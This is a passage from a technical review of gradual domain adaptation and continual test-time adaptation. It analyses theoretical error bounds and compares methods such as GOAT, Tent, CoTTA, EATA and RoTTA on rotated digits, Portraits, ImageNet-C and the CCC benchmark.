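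A limit on W∞ is stricter than necessary, since one stray image could violate it. If a share η of the points moves further than ρ, the proof still works, but the share of wrong pseudo-labels can rise by up to η, which adds 2η to the bound on the new loss. A few stray points therefore raise the bound only slightly in one step, but in the mixed sequence η is 5%, which adds ten percentage points at every step, before any compounding. A useful definition of gradual change is that nearly all the points of each class move by less than the model's margin between updates.

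Each step also needs enough data to learn from. In Wu and He's later test, where gradual self-training did badly, each 10-degree step had just 32 images, whereas Kumar and colleagues had 2,000 images for every 2.6 degrees.

### Assumptions

The guarantee for the margin case depends on the following conditions:

- Some model in the class has a low ramp loss on every domain. It can be a different model each time, so the labelling rule is allowed to change.
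- Each class moves by less than the margin, 1/R, at every step.
- The share of each label stays the same.
- The model class is simple enough, and each batch large enough, for the batch to represent its domain.
- The order of the domains is known. *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains* (2021) drops this condition and tries to discover the order from the data.

The evenly filled circle cannot meet the first two conditions at once. Some points always lie next to the boundary, so any margin wide enough to cover a step has data inside it. The second condition is also hard to check in practice, because measuring how each class moves requires labels that are not available. Kumar and colleagues do not measure ρ or R in their experiments.

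Fixed label frequencies matter because a model's errors can be concentrated in a rare class. Suppose 1% of the source examples are negative and the model gets all of them wrong, for a total error of 1%. If negatives later make up half the data, its error rises to about 50%, even though the distribution within each class hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues still list severe label shift among the limitations of their 2026 method.

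Portraits does not meet this condition, since the proportion of women changes over the years, yet gradual self-training still improved accuracy there. It did much worse when Kumar and colleagues extended the stream from 14,000 to 20,000 intermediate images and tested on the next 2,000. Its accuracy was then 60.6%, compared with 57.4% for self-training on pooled data and 56.5% for self-training on the target alone. Error accumulation over the extra steps cannot fully explain the drop, because self-training on the target alone, which skips all the intermediate steps, did even worse.

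## 2021–2026: how error grows with the number of steps, and building missing steps

Kumar and colleagues' bound at least doubles with every step, yet their method worked well over 20 to 40 steps. In 2022, *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* tried to close this gap with a bound that adds error at each step instead of multiplying it. The error on the final target is at most

source error + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

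T is the number of steps and n is the number of unlabelled examples per step. O omits constant factors, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. In this section, Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between consecutive domains, so TΔ is the length of the path from source to target. The theorem holds for any Wasserstein distance Wₚ with p ≥ 1, including W₁, the average carrying distance. The distance is measured between joint distributions, with the label treated as an extra coordinate, so a point whose label flips from −1 to +1 moves by 2.

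### From two domains to many

The proof starts with one model and two domains, P and Q. Moving an input by one unit changes the model's score by at most R, and changing the score or the label by one unit changes the loss by at most ρ. A point whose input moves by a and whose label moves by b therefore changes its loss by at most ρ(Ra + b). Averaging over the cheapest plan for carrying P to Q gives the first lemma:

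|loss on P − loss on Q| ≤ ρ√(R² + 1) · Wₚ(P, Q)

In one round of self-training, the old model labels n examples from the new domain, and a new model learns from those labels. The paper shows that the new model's loss on the new domain exceeds the old model's loss on the old domain by at most O(Wₚ + 1/√n). The proof assumes that the new model reproduces the old one's output on every training example, so the two can differ only on other inputs, by an amount that shrinks as n grows. Adding up T rounds gives a bound of source error + O(TΔ + T/√n).

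This sum always grows with T, although experiments had found that extra steps can help. The paper therefore adds an argument from online learning, which treats the stream as a single sequence of nT examples. A buffer collects n examples, the model updates, and the buffer empties. Existing results for such sequences bound the loss on the last domain by the sum of three quantities:

- the model's average loss over all the domains
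- the largest amount by which any model's loss on the last domain exceeds its average loss
- a measure of the model class's flexibility, which shrinks roughly as 1/√(nT)

The second quantity is of order TΔ/2, much like Wu and He's drift term. The third quantity falls as T grows while the rest of the bound rises, so the total bound has a minimum.

### The best number of steps

Without constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on T is

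f(T) = TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

T = (1 / (2(1 + Δ√n)))^(2/3)

This is never more than 0.63, so the formula gives less than one step. The paper avoids this by setting a limit, Δ_max, on the average step size. Covering the distance L from source to target then takes at least L/Δ_max steps, and the paper recommends the larger of the two numbers. If Δ_max is no greater than L, the larger number is always L/Δ_max, because it is at least 1. For example, if L = 1 and Δ_max = 0.05, the paper recommends 20 steps.

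But the bound is lower for one large jump than for many short steps. Along the shortest path, TΔ equals L however many steps there are. With 2,000 examples per step, the other two terms add about 0.04 for a single step and 0.47 for 21 steps.

The hidden logarithms could move the minimum above one step, but they also make the bound useless. For the three-layer networks in the paper's experiments, the logarithmic term is a constant times √((ln nT)⁷/(nT)). If the constant is 1, this term alone is about 19 for T = 21 steps of n = 2,000 examples each, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

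The online-learning argument also doesn't improve on the simpler sum, which was already a valid bound. The final theorem's bound contains every term of that sum and adds new ones. Its minimum therefore comes from unnecessary terms and doesn't show whether the true error has a minimum.

In the paper's experiments, target error first fell and then rose as the number of steps, T, increased, which suggests that an intermediate number of steps works best. The researchers used rotated digits, Portraits, Cover Type and Color-Shift MNIST, in which every pixel of a digit gets brighter by the same amount. For each dataset, they tried three values of n, the number of examples per step, and a range of values of T, with 20 runs per setting. Since n was fixed as T increased, more steps also meant more data, so the experiments do not show how much of the initial gain came from shorter steps. Kumar and colleagues'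 margin argument explains that gain better than the linear bound does, because shorter steps let fewer points cross the boundary before the model labels them.

### Why the linear bound does not show that adapting helps

The first lemma holds for any model in the class, so it also applies to the unadapted model. Applied directly from source to target, it gives

unadapted loss on target ≤ source loss + ρ√(R² + 1) · Wₚ(source, target)

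By the triangle inequality, the distance on the right is at most TΔ. The bound also has no T/√n term, because the unadapted model never learns from a new sample. Its guarantee is therefore at least as good as the adapted model's, and much better if the target moves away and comes back, because the distance then returns to zero while TΔ keeps growing.

Under its assumptions, the theorem limits the damage that gradual self-training can do, but it does not prove any benefit. This follows from the self-training step, because a model that reproduces all the old outputs has learned nothing new. Kumar and colleagues' method used hard labels and regularisation to avoid simply reproducing them.

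In their example with two points, each point moves by 4/3 in total, so with R = 1 the bound allows a loss of at least 4/3, although the ramp loss cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative about both the self-trained model, which ends with no mistakes, and the unadapted model, which ends with both points wrong. In general, the bound becomes uninformative once the average point has moved by about one margin, 1/R. If every point starts with a full margin and moves by less than that, the unadapted model makes no mistakes either.

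The linear bound is compatible with exponential growth in the error. In the corrected version of Kumar and colleagues' example, the error rises from 1% to nearly 25% in ten steps. More points move in each round, so the W₁ distance per step grows as fast as the error. About 24% of the points cross the boundary, each moving 1.45 units in total, so the total W₁ distance is about 0.35. Because the labels don't change and R = 1, the lemma bounds the rise in loss at 35 percentage points, which is more than the actual rise. Measured by W∞, the distance is the same in every round, but a single step in which points cross the boundary is 0.95 long, which gives a bound of 95 points. The bound is therefore linear in T for a fixed Δ, but that Δ can already be too large for the bound to be useful.

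With W₁, the bound can favour a path on which self-training fails. Replacing 5% of the source images with target images at each of 20 steps produces a path whose length equals the W₁ distance between source and target, which is the shortest possible. This is the mixed digit sequence on which gradual self-training failed. Using Wₚ with a larger p penalises moving a few points a long way, but it also loosens the bound.

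Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for their 2026 method, using the sum of the W₁ distances between consecutive domains' features. This bound also holds for any fixed classifier, so it has the same limitation.

### Putting unordered data in order

If the intermediate data have no time stamps, an algorithm must work out their order. Chen and Chao proposed one, the Intermediate Domain Labeler, in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains* (2021). In a comparison table from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced dynamic weighting, it scored 87.5% on rotated digits and 85.5% on Portraits, against 83.8% and 82.6% for gradual self-training with the original order. On Cover Type it did slightly worse, 72.1% against 73.5%. The table combines results from different set-ups, so small differences mean little.

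An algorithm cannot always recover the order of snapshots from similarity alone. Suppose someone shuffles the snapshots of the two rotating clusters from steps 1 to 59. At step 1 the clusters have turned by 3 degrees. At step 59 they have turned by 177 degrees, which without labels looks the same as 3 degrees the other way, so both snapshots are equally close to the source. An algorithm that starts with step 59 and works backwards will make only small moves, but it will give every point the wrong label.

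### Generating the missing steps

Sometimes there are no intermediate data at all. The 2022 theory suggested constructing them along the shortest path between source and target, and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* turned this into an algorithm called GOAT in 2023. It uses optimal transport, the problem of finding the cheapest plan for carrying one distribution to another. With m source examples and n target examples, GOAT works as follows:

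1. Train a network on the labelled source data. Use its early layers as the encoder and its later layers as the first classifier, h₀.
2. Encode all the source and target examples as features z.
3. Find the transport plan γ that minimises the total of γᵢⱼ · c(zᵢ, zⱼ), where c is the cost of carrying source point i to target point j. Each source point sends out a total weight of 1/m, and each target point receives 1/n.
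4. For each step t from 1 to T, and for every pair with γᵢⱼ above zero, create the point ((T − t)/T) · zᵢ + (t/T) · zⱼ. These points form domain t, and the last domain consists of the real target features.
5. Label the points in domain t with the classifier hₜ₋₁, drop the 10% with the least confident labels, and train hₜ on the rest. Training can also weight the points by γᵢⱼ.
6. After step T, use h_T on the target.

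When some real intermediate domains are available, GOAT generates more between each neighbouring pair. An exact optimal transport plan between samples of size m and n matches at most m + n − 1 pairs of points, but when both samples have size n, finding it takes time of order n³ log n. An approximate plan takes about n², but then needs an extra step to remove pairs with tiny weights.

GOAT interpolates features instead of pixels because averaging the pixels of an upright 7 and a tilted 7 produces a faint double exposure, not a 7 at an angle in between. In the experiments, features from the second of four convolutional layers worked clearly better than raw pixels and also better than features from deeper layers.

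The plan has to pair points of the same class, but the algorithm has no target labels to check this. If the two clusters have turned by 120 degrees, each source cluster is 120 degrees from its true destination and only 60 degrees from the other cluster. The plan that moves points the least therefore swaps the classes, and every generated step leads to the wrong labels. A real snapshot at 60 degrees would fix this, because each 60-degree turn would be small enough to match correctly. The method's stated assumption, that the same features imply the same label probabilities in every domain, also rules out a 180-degree turn.

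The experiments rotated digits by 45 degrees and varied the number of real intermediate domains from zero to four. The table shows target accuracy in percent, first for gradual self-training and then for GOAT with four generated domains in each gap.

| Real intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.3 → 47.5 | 40.5 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 74.2 | 63.0 → 66.5 |
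| 2 | 61.6 → 70.3 | 67.6 → 90.3 | 77.0 → 77.2 | 66.9 → 69.8 |
| 4 | 75.5 → 82.7 | 77.4 → 91.3 | 82.0 → 81.8 | 67.7 → 69.4 |

Generated steps helped most on Color-Shift MNIST, where the true change is a straight line between images. They helped on rotated digits only when there were at least two real domains. They made almost no difference on Portraits, while four real domains raised accuracy by nearly nine points.

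The quality of the pairing mattered too. In the rotated-digit test, the target consisted of the same 50,000 images as the source, so the researchers knew the true pairs. The pairs from GOAT's plan worked nearly as well as the true ones, whereas random pairs gave little or no improvement over gradual self-training. This test was unusually favourable because real targets rarely contain an exact counterpart of every source example.

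### Steps from a physical model

Engineers who know what changed can simulate the missing steps. In *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tried to detect damage in a simulated three-span bridge using labelled data from a two-span one. They simulated 16 intermediate bridges, gradually moving an extra support along the deck while increasing its mass and stiffness from zero. The inputs were each bridge's first 15 natural frequencies with a little noise. At each step, they used a classifier trained on one bridge to label the data from the next.

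With no intermediate bridges, a linear classifier was 44.4% accurate, the same as calling every sample healthy. With all 16, it was 99.9% accurate. Shorter chains reached 57.2% with two bridges, 93.6% with four and 98.6% with six, but Dardeno and colleagues chose these chains using the target labels, so those three figures are upper limits. The method also used labels for 20% of the healthy samples from every bridge, so it had more information than GOAT and could use those labels to correct drift at each step.

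### Dynamic weighting, semi-dual transport and flow matching

More recent methods change how the model moves between domains. Wang and colleagues train on two neighbouring domains at once, minimising

(1 − ϱ) · loss on the older domain + ϱ · loss on the newer domain

The weight ϱ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the model makes new pseudo-labels for each small batch. The method's best result on digits rotated by 45 degrees, 97.6%, used four real intermediate domains. With no real intermediate domains, it reached 81.5% to 83.6%, and adding one raised this to at least 95.9%. On Portraits, the headline result is 87.1%, but the best result in the breakdown by number of domains is 86.1%.

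They also tested whether the schedule for ϱ matters, using only the source and target. With four steps, equal increases gave 88.1% on the digits, compared with 84.1% for a constant ϱ of 0.5 and 86.1% for random values. But their main results list 83.6% for what appears to be the same setting as the 88.1%. This 4.5-point gap is larger than the differences between schedules, so the evidence for equal increases is weak.

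Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, generate intermediate data without real intermediate domains. Earlier flow-based methods estimate the target's probability density and push source points towards regions of high density. A bad estimate can send the points to places where there are no target data. The new method, E-SUOT, instead learns from target samples where points should go. At each step it trains a network w that scores possible destinations, then trains a map M to minimise

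‖x − M(x)‖² / (2η) − w(M(x))

The first term penalises long moves, the second rewards good destinations, and η sets the balance between them. This is a semi-dual form of optimal transport. Source points keep their true labels as they move, so the classifier can train on those instead of its own pseudo-labels. But the labels are correct only if the map keeps the classes apart, and the paper lists label shift and concept drift among its limitations.

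Huang and colleagues use flow matching, which learns the direction in which features should move. Training picks a random point on the line between two feature vectors from neighbouring domains, zₗ and zᵣ, and trains a network to predict the displacement zᵣ − zₗ. A second network moves labelled source features to the current domain, where the original classifier must still classify them correctly. Without this requirement, accuracy fell by 2.0 points on rotated digits and by 2.8 on Portraits and Cover Type. The method needs real intermediate domains in the correct order. When the researchers used only one intermediate domain between 0 and 60 degrees, the best position was near the midpoint.

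These methods are hard to rank from the published numbers. The table compares each method's accuracy in its own paper with its accuracy in Chen and colleagues' tests, which gave every method the same compressed features as input.

| Method | Rotated MNIST, own paper | Rotated MNIST (45 degrees), shared features | Portraits, own paper | Portraits, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | – | 58.4 | – | 71.2 |
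| GOAT | 86.4 | 65.0 | 83.6 | 74.9 |
| Dynamic weighting | 97.6 | 60.3 | 87.1 | 84.3 |
| E-SUOT | 72.1 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Flow matching | 97.0 | Not tested | 87.6 | Not tested |

With the shared features, dynamic weighting scored 37 points lower on the digits, even though both papers rotate them by 45 degrees. On this test, five of the nine methods that Chen and colleagues compared with theirs did slightly worse than the unadapted model. E-SUOT's lead depends on how it measures the difference from the target. With any of three other measures, its digit accuracy fell from 72.1% to about 60%, close to the unadapted model. Without target labels, users would have difficulty knowing which measure to choose.

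Flow matching and dynamic weighting had similar results in their own papers. Flow matching reached 99.2% on Color-Shift MNIST and 76.1% on Cover Type, while dynamic weighting reached 98.3% and 74.2%. Huang and colleagues leave dynamic weighting out of their comparison, although several researchers helped develop both methods.

### Bridging a gap and following a stream

GOAT and E-SUOT both start with samples from the source and the final target, then build the intermediate steps between them. This suits an offline problem, such as adapting a model from one known hospital scanner to another. The designer can choose the number of steps, space them evenly, and try again if the result is poor.

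With a stream, the final target is unknown and may not exist. A learner can generate steps between the previous batch and the current one, but it cannot interpolate towards data it has not yet received. Changing how often it updates does not change the path the data take. Even if the shifts stay small, TΔ can keep growing for as long as the model is in use.

These methods also need data that a deployed system may not have. GOAT needs features from both ends of each gap, while E-SUOT and flow matching need labelled source examples throughout. A model on a phone or in a car may have only its weights and the latest batch of inputs.

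## 2021–2022: updating the model during use, without source data

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons why a deployed model may have to adapt without source data. The data may be private, commercially valuable or too large to send with the model, or the device may lack the computing power to process them again. An earlier method, test-time training, updated a network during use by teaching it to recognise image rotations, but the developer had to include this task in the original training. Tent needs only a trained network and the incoming data.

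Tent assumes a fixed target. In 2022, Qin Wang and colleagues introduced a continual form of the problem, in which no signal marks where one domain ends and the next begins. The change can be slow, as with weather, or sudden, as when a car leaves a tunnel and its camera is overexposed. Predictions must also be immediate, because a car at 60 miles per hour travels about 27 metres every second. Wulfmeier and colleagues' 26-minute updates would be far too slow.

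### ImageNet-C and the 15 corruptions

Most early tests used data from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C to measure how well classifiers cope with common kinds of image damage. It starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity:

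- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to 10,000 small photographs in 10 or 100 classes.

At first, researchers adapted a model to each corruption separately and reset it before the next. Qin Wang and colleagues instead ran all 15 corruptions, at the highest severity, in one sequence without resetting the model. The model processes each image once per corruption, and its score is its average error over the whole sequence.

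### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x in two steps:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, output = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, while γ (the scale) and β (the shift) are parameters learned in training. An unadapted network uses μ and σ from the source data. The simplest form of adaptation replaces them with those of the current test batch and changes nothing else.

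This normalisation works well when the corruption scales or shifts a feature evenly. If fog halves a feature's value and adds 3, its mean and standard deviation change accordingly, and the normalisation cancels the effect. On the CIFAR-10-C sequence, this step alone reduced the error from 43.5% to 20.4%.

The method depends on each batch containing the usual mix of classes. Suppose a feature averages +1 on cars and −1 on pedestrians. In a balanced batch its mean is 0, so subtracting the mean leaves both classes where they were. On a motorway, where nearly every image shows a car, the batch mean is close to +1. Subtracting it moves the cars close to 0, the original midpoint between the two classes.

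Small batches also give unreliable averages. One remedy, which Maharana and colleagues describe, is to mix the source mean μ_S with the mean μ_T of n test images:

μ = (N₀μ_S + nμ_T) / (N₀ + n)

The same applies to the variance. With N₀ = 16 and n = 64, the test images have 80% of the weight. But it is hard to choose the best N₀ without target labels.

### Tent

Tent re-estimates μ and σ from each batch and also adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions,

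H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. After predicting a batch, Tent takes one gradient step with learning rate η:

γ ← γ − η ∂H/∂γ, β ← β − η ∂H/∂β

(The diagram in the Tent paper and the formulas in Maharana and colleagues' survey have a plus sign, which would increase the entropy.) The new values take effect from the next batch. In most networks, γ and β make up less than 1% of the parameters. In the Tent paper's tests, updating all the parameters never did better than the unadapted model.

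Kumar and colleagues had found that a model learns little from its own soft labels because it already fits them. Minimizing entropy avoids this problem because entropy can keep falling until the model puts all the probability on one class.

The argument for using entropy is that confident predictions are more often correct, which Dequan Wang and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-100-C. However, the changes in entropy and loss that Tent produced on this dataset were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

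Tent's average error on ImageNet-C over all severities was 44.0% when the model was reset before each corruption, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. But when the source was handwritten digits and the target was photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also did not help on new test photographs that researchers had collected by repeating the original procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

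### One entropy update, worked through

Suppose a model has two classes, A and B, and one normalised feature. Its score is z = γx̄ + β, and the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The entropy's gradient with respect to the score is

∂H/∂z = −z · p(1 − p)

Take an image with x̄ = 1, and let γ = 1.386 and β = 0. The model then gives A a probability of 80%. The gradient is −1.386 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.222, and because x̄ = 1, this is also the gradient for both γ and β. A learning rate of 1, much larger than in practice, makes the effect easy to see:

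| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 1.386 | 1.608 |
| β | 0 | 0.222 |
| Probability of A | 80% | 86% |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Log loss if the image is A | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Log loss if the image is B | 1.61 | 1.98 |

The update doesn't use the true label, so the model becomes more confident in A by the same amount whether A is right or wrong. If A is wrong, the loss rises about five times as much as it would have fallen if A were right. Even if the model is right on exactly 80% of such images, its average loss rises slightly.

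The update can still improve accuracy because other images share γ and β. For an image with x̄ = −0.1, it changes the score from −0.14, which means B, to 0.06, which means A. This corrects a mistake if the image belongs to A and causes one if it belongs to B.

Class balance matters here too. An image with x̄ = −1, which the model would label B with 80% confidence, raises γ by 0.222 but lowers β by 0.222. If both images are in the batch, the changes in β cancel and the boundary stays in place. If most predictions are A, β can keep rising until the model labels everything A. The entropy of its predictions would then be close to zero, the lowest possible value of Tent's loss.

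### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration

Qin Wang and colleagues' method, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the network. The student, with weights θ, learns from labels that the teacher, with weights θ′, produces. After each update, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ

The teacher is a running average of past students, so one bad update changes it very little. Its probabilities y′ serve as soft labels for the student, which minimises −Σ y′_c log ŷ_c, where ŷ are the student's predictions. The teacher makes the final predictions.

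When the source model's prediction for an image has low confidence, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 copies of the image, randomly altered with, for example, blur, noise or flips. It skips this step when the source model's confidence is high, because altering those images sometimes made the predictions worse.

CoTTA also restores some of the student's weights after every update. Each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its source value:

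W ← M · W₀ + (1 − M) · W

M is 1 for the weights to restore and 0 for the others. Over 50 updates, about 39% of the weights return to the source at least once. Restoring weights in this way allows CoTTA to update every weight in the network, while Tent adjusts only γ and β.

On the CIFAR-10-C sequence, Tent without resets had an average error of 20.7%. An averaged teacher reduced this to 18.3%, averaging over altered copies reduced it further to 17.4%, and random restoration brought it to 16.2%. Restoration helped most in the later part of the sequence.

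### EATA: choosing images and protecting weights

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, found that uncertain predictions can make Tent worse. Their method, EATA, gives each image x the weight

S(x) = e^(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀ and cos(p(x), m) < ε, otherwise 0

where p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities and m is a running average of the predictions used in earlier updates. The first condition removes uncertain predictions. The threshold E₀ is 0.4 times the highest possible entropy, which for two classes means a confidence of about 92%. EATA would skip the 80% prediction in the worked example, but it would still learn from a wrong answer given with 95% confidence.

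The second condition removes predictions that resemble recent ones, which also helps balance the classes. On ImageNet, the similarity threshold ε is 0.05. If m is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 and passes. If recent updates came mostly from one class, another confident prediction of that class has a similarity near 1, and EATA excludes it.

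On the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the entropy condition lowered Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Adding the similarity condition lowered it only slightly further, to 65.0%, but reduced the number of images used for updates from about 27,000 to 19,000 of the 50,000 images.

EATA also adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights θ⁰:

penalty = λ Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the source model's loss with respect to parameter i, so the penalty is greatest for parameters that strongly affect the original predictions. Computing it requires unlabelled images that resemble the source data. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 and say that 500 are enough for ImageNet-C.

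In their test on the full ImageNet-C sequence, Tent without resets broke down after three corruptions, and its accuracy fell towards zero even on undamaged images. EATA without resets averaged 52.0% error, almost the same as the 52.2% it reached with a reset before each corruption, and its accuracy on undamaged images stayed close to the original.

### RoTTA: a balanced memory for correlated streams

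The 15-corruption sequence changes the domain but shuffles the images, so each batch contains a mix of classes. In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) point out that real streams are rarely mixed this way. A car passes many vehicles in a row on a motorway, and a security camera records more people after work. Yuan and colleagues simulate such streams by drawing batches in which a few classes dominate.

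Their method, RoTTA, learns from a small memory of recent images and gives every class an equal share of the space. It has no true labels, so it sorts images by predicted class. It prefers to keep images with a low score on

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−A/N)) + U / log C

where A is the image's age, N the memory's capacity, U the entropy of its prediction and C the number of classes. The age term rises only from 0.5 to 1, while the uncertainty term can range from 0 to 1. A fully confident image therefore never scores above 1, however old it is, whereas a new image with more than half the maximum entropy always does. Right after a sudden change, when new images tend to have uncertain predictions, this rule favours old ones. *BP-TTA* (2026) identifies the same weakness, noting that RoTTA's memory lags behind the current domain when domains change often.

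RoTTA uses the memory to update long-term normalisation statistics, which start at the source values:

μ_g ← (1 − α)μ_g + αμ_memory

The variance follows the same rule. RoTTA then trains a student with an averaged teacher, as CoTTA does, but gives older images less weight. On its correlated streams, it reduced average error by more than 5.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5% on CIFAR-100-C compared with the best earlier method.

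### Early results on the sequence

Qin Wang and colleagues compared four approaches on all three versions of the sequence. The table gives each approach's average error in percent. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over ten orders of the corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 43.5 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Batch statistics only | 20.4 | 35.4 | 72.1 |
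| Tent, no resets | 20.7 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| CoTTA | 16.2 | 32.5 | 63.0 |

Most of the improvement on the CIFAR datasets came from re-estimating the statistics. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error had reached 90.4% by the final corruption, compared with 41.2% for the unadapted model.

Tent's 66.5% error on ImageNet-C seems to contradict Niu and colleagues, who saw its accuracy fall towards zero. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) also reports an average error of 84.4% for Tent on this sequence, slightly worse than the unadapted model. Test length probably explains much of the difference. According to Maharana and colleagues, the sequence that Qin Wang's group introduced has 5,000 images per corruption, while the other two groups used all 50,000.

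The CIFAR sequence is also too short to test an averaged teacher properly. With batches of 200 images, the model is updated 50 times per corruption and 750 times in total. At α = 0.999, a common setting, the source weights still make up 47% of the teacher at the end (0.999⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.47). *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeated the sequence 100 times and found that CoTTA degraded even with a slower teacher.

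Another limitation is that the corruptions change abruptly. Qin Wang and colleagues therefore tried a gradual version, in which each corruption strengthened from level 1 to level 5 and weakened again before the next began. The images were easier on average, and the unadapted model's error was only 24.8%. CoTTA's error was 10.4%, but Tent's was 30.7%, worse than not adapting. Each corruption now had nine stages instead of one, which probably gave Tent many more updates in which to accumulate errors.

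In both versions, each corruption is applied separately to the same clean photographs, so the data does not move steadily away from the source. Pulling the weights back towards the source is therefore a sensible precaution. It would not be sensible for the rotating clusters, because by step 60 the source model is wrong about every input, and both CoTTA's restoration and EATA's penalty would pull the adapted model towards it.

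### What each method assumes

The mechanisms imply different limits on the data. The table describes CoTTA as applied to a network with batch normalisation.

| Method | Label balance | Batch size | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics only | Usual class mix in every batch | Usually 64 or more | Any speed, if each batch comes from one domain |
| Tent | Usual class mix; otherwise β drifts towards common classes | Usually 64 or more | Slow enough that an update from one batch suits the next |
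| CoTTA | Usual class mix in every batch | Usually 64 or more | Slow, or never far from the source; with α = 0.999 the teacher takes about 700 updates to replace half its weights |
| EATA | Some imbalance, which the similarity condition reduces | 64 in the paper | Can be fast, if good weights stay near the source weights |
| RoTTA | Strong imbalance, if predicted labels are accurate enough to sort the memory | Can predict single images, using stored statistics | Slower than the memory replaces its images |

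When these assumptions fail, adapting can be worse than not adapting. On images with Gaussian noise, the unadapted ImageNet model was 2.2% accurate. With one image per batch, Tent and a version of EATA without the weight penalty both fell to 0.1%, which is chance level. When Niu and colleagues let each update use the latest 64 images, accuracy rose to 29.5% for Tent and 32.4% for the EATA version.

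They also mixed all 15 corruptions, so that a single batch contained several domains. At the highest severity, accuracy was 18.0% for the unadapted model, 2.3% for Tent and 26.6% for EATA.

### Methods in use in 2026

Maharana and colleagues divide current methods into three families. Optimisation-based methods change the training loss, filter the pseudo-labels or restore old weights. Parameter-efficient methods adjust normalisation layers or select which other layers to update. Architecture-based methods add something to the network, such as a teacher, small trainable modules called adapters, or trainable changes to the input called visual prompts.

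The survey recommends teacher–student methods when memory allows because their results are the most consistent, but storing two networks roughly doubles memory use. For phones and other small devices, it suggests methods that train only small added modules, use a form of normalisation that needs fewer resources, or adapt without computing gradients.

Batch normalisation has become less central because many newer networks are transformers, which normalise each input separately. Of the 34 representative methods in the survey, 13 require a network with batch normalisation. Qin Wang and colleagues tested a transformer with only one batch normalisation layer on marking objects and road areas in driving scenes. It scored 56.7 without adaptation, 52.0 when the layer's statistics were re-estimated, and 58.6 with CoTTA.

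The rule against using source data has also loosened. At least seven of the 34 methods use a small amount of source data, or statistics computed from it, in addition to the trained weights. Researchers have developed nearly all of the methods on images, and work on text streams has only recently begun.

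## 2022–2026: why models that keep adapting collapse, and what prevents it

An adapting model can lose accuracy because the data have become harder or because its own updates have damaged it. The 15-corruption sequence mixes these causes because some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy may fall only because a difficult one has arrived. Press and colleagues therefore built Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a test that holds difficulty constant, so that a lasting decline must come from the model's updates.

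### A long stream of constant difficulty

CCC applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each photograph, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. To move from motion blur to Gaussian noise, for example, it weakens the blur or strengthens the noise one step at a time. It chooses steps that keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard image network, close to a target: 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard. Finding combinations of equal difficulty took 463 million test images. Each step supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, and each run has 7.5 million, ten times as many as the full 15-corruption sequence.

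The table gives average accuracy in percent for ResNet-50.

| Method | 15 corruptions, once | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its weight penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
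| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Re-estimating the batch statistics is a useful control because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors cannot accumulate. It reached 27.9% accuracy on CCC-Medium. Tent uses the same statistics, so its fall to 1.4% comes from its entropy updates.

Some of these failures did not show up on the shorter sequence. EATA without its weight penalty beat the full method there, but fell to 1.1% on CCC-Medium. CoTTA seemed stable at 34.0% on the shorter sequence, but ended well below the unadapted model on all three levels of CCC.

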